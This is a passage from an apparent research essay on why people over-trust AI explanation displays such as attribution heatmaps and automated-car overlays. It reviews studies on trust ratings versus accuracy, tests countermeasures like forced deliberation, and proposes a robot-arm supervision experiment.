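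Viewers may also trust a heatmap because it matches their own idea of what matters. The confident wrong answers in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues fit this explanation. One data scientist, shown the charts with scrambled labels, came up with a story about education, marriage and full-time work that they said "makes actual sense". People could easily do the same with a heatmap that highlights a red cube. None of these experiments varied only how well a heatmap matched the viewer's expectations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

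There is less evidence that people read colour and precision as certainty. Most of the data scientists in the first study by Kaur and colleagues were confused by the numbers on the charts but kept using them. Many also did not notice that two charts had different scales, and misjudged how much each input contributed. Viewers of a live overlay can easily make the same mistake when the software rescales every frame.

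Strong colours can also hide how much the weak ones add up to. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they used attribution scores to predict a model's output. Those who saw scores for and against each answer often looked only at the longest bars. On a heatmap, one red patch scoring 0.30 would draw the eye, even if 70 faint patches scoring 0.01 each added up to 0.70.

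Finally, people watching a live display have little time to check each heatmap. An overlay that changes twice a second produces 1,200 maps in ten minutes. Even a viewer who suspects a fault cannot run a masking test before the gripper closes. Lack of time is a plausible cause of over-trust, but the experiments described so far did not vary how long people had to check a moving system.

### Displays in automated cars

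Studies of drivers come closer to live supervision. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulator with a car that sometimes failed to respond to a hazard and gave no warning. The drivers had to notice and take over. Each drove with one of four displays projected onto the view ahead:

- nothing extra
- boxes around the objects the system had detected
- a line showing the path the system planned to take
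- both the boxes and the path

During a failure, the display gave drivers an accurate clue, such as a missing box around a pedestrian or a planned path that ran straight through the hazard. The boxes improved drivers' situational awareness the most, while the planned path increased trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings would therefore not have chosen the one that most improved awareness.

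This result needs repeating because there were only 12 drivers per display. Also, the boxes and paths are outputs of the driving system, not attributions. A missing box means the system has not detected the pedestrian, whereas a dark patch on a heatmap could mean either that the pedestrian did not affect the chosen output or that the attribution method missed the effect.

Earlier work also found that trust and awareness can change independently. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), one study found that showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental workload. Another found that colouring the objects in the driver's view by type improved awareness without changing trust.

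In the simulator, the clues to hidden hazards became visible 50 to 70 metres ahead. At 50 kilometres per hour, the driver has only 3.6 to 5 seconds to notice the problem, interpret it and act.

None of these studies tested an attribution heatmap, and I don't know of any experiment that compares how many of a robot's errors supervisors accept with and without a heatmap.

### Trust ratings offered as evidence

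Many papers report higher trust as an achievement. *What's Happening* (2025) describes a display that explains a self-driving car's actions, and reports that the share of people who did not trust autonomous driving fell from 47.4% to 14.2% after they used it. This drop is good only if the car deserved the extra trust, and would be alarming if the car missed pedestrians.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), a study of smoother heatmaps, shows that ratings and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The researchers trained image classifiers in three ways. The first had ordinary training. The second also trained on images altered to cause mistakes, which tends to produce cleaner gradient maps. The third added a step that smooths the network's internal activations. The researchers showed gradient maps from all three to 65 graduate students with experience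 in computer vision, who rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5.

| | Ordinary training | Altered images and smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.14 |
| Errors on clothing images | 10.1% | 19.7% |
| Errors on photographs of objects | 9.1% | 19.2% |
| Masking-test score, clothing | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Masking-test score, objects | 0.20 | 0.24 |

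The students gave much higher trust ratings to a classifier that made about twice as many errors on ordinary images and whose maps did only slightly better on the masking test. This classifier was far better at handling images deliberately altered to fool it, with 53.9% accuracy on the object photographs compared with 4.8% for the other classifier. That might be a good reason to prefer it where tampering is a concern, but the students could not learn this from a heatmap. Their comments suggest a simpler reason for the ratings. One student praised the smoothed maps, commenting "better matches the object".

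*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains an agent in a strategy game with graphs of how the number of one type of unit affects another. Eight experienced players gave the explanations average trust ratings above 4 out of 5. The study also tested whether the players could predict what would happen next in the game, which is a more useful measure than trust. They got 8 of 8 answers right with the graphs, compared with 4 of 8 with Shapley-based scores. Even if all the answers were independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The paper calls the study exploratory.

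Unlike the prediction task, the trust ratings had no right or wrong answers, and they covered only the new method. In a separate test on a small version of the game, the method predicted the agent's actions correctly 86% of the time. An average trust rating above 4 doesn't show whether players could recognise the 14% of actions that the method predicted wrongly.

Trust ratings can still show whether people are likely to use a tool and whether a new design has changed how they feel about it. They would be more useful for detecting over-trust if researchers collected them separately for right and wrong decisions, because people with well-judged trust should give lower ratings when the policy is wrong. A high average could even be a sign of over-trust, since people in the meal experiment who reported more trust in the AI followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace.

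### Countermeasures and their costs

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think before they followed the AI. Some participants had to answer before they saw its advice and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The table combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another:

| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
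|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

This is the clearest measured reduction in over-trust among these studies, but people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, and people found the system more complex. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

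A 30-second wait is useless to someone supervising a moving robot. Deciding before seeing the heatmap would work better when developers or auditors review recordings. They could write down whether they think the arm will reach the cube, then turn on the heatmap and see whether it changes their minds.

A simpler option is to show the AI's confidence without an explanation. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, this gave about the same overall accuracy as showing explanations, and people caught more of the AI's errors on two of the three tasks. However, the confidence has to match how often the AI is right, and the researchers had to correct their review classifiers' confidence scores before showing them. Showing confidence also cannot help with errors the AI makes confidently. Many robot policies output a movement with no confidence attached. Developers could run such a policy several times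 with different random noise and show how much the movements vary, but large variation might only mean that two routes around an obstacle are equally good.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a display that highlighted words supporting both the AI's answer and the alternative when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with uncertain recommendations, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the version with highlights chosen by a person rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

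Warnings alone seem to have little effect, as in the shortcut study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial on the charts, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These results suggest that a paragraph in the manual will not be enough to meet the aim of the EU's rules on automation bias.

Other proposals remain untested as ways to reduce over-trust:

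- **A random-weights map alongside the real one.** Viewers could do the parameter-randomisation check by eye, but two maps that looked different might make them too confident. The second map also takes up screen space and computing time.
- **A fixed colour scale with a legend.** This would stop weak maps from looking strong, but people might ignore a display that usually looked dull.
- **An AI that argues against itself.** Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system could present doubts even when it agrees with the person. This would take time to read and might lead people to reject good decisions.
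- **Verification instead of explanation.** Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to check AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, without relying on explanations produced afterwards. This takes expert time, and their position paper argues for the change without measuring its effect on reliance.

An experiment with the robot arm could test the random-weights map. Researchers would record 100 attempts, including 20 in which the arm misses the cube because someone has moved the fixture, and pause each recording just before the gripper closes. Operators would then have three seconds to choose "continue" or "stop". Researchers would randomly assign each operator to see no overlay, the ordinary overlay, or the ordinary overlay with the random-weights map beside it.

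If operators accepted 75% of misses with the ordinary overlay, a study would need about 150 judgements of misses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Eight operators per group would provide 160, but the study would need considerably more people because one person's answers tend to be similar. The researchers should also count how often each group stops the arm when it was about to succeed, because a display that made operators stop every attempt would eliminate accepted misses but make the robot useless.
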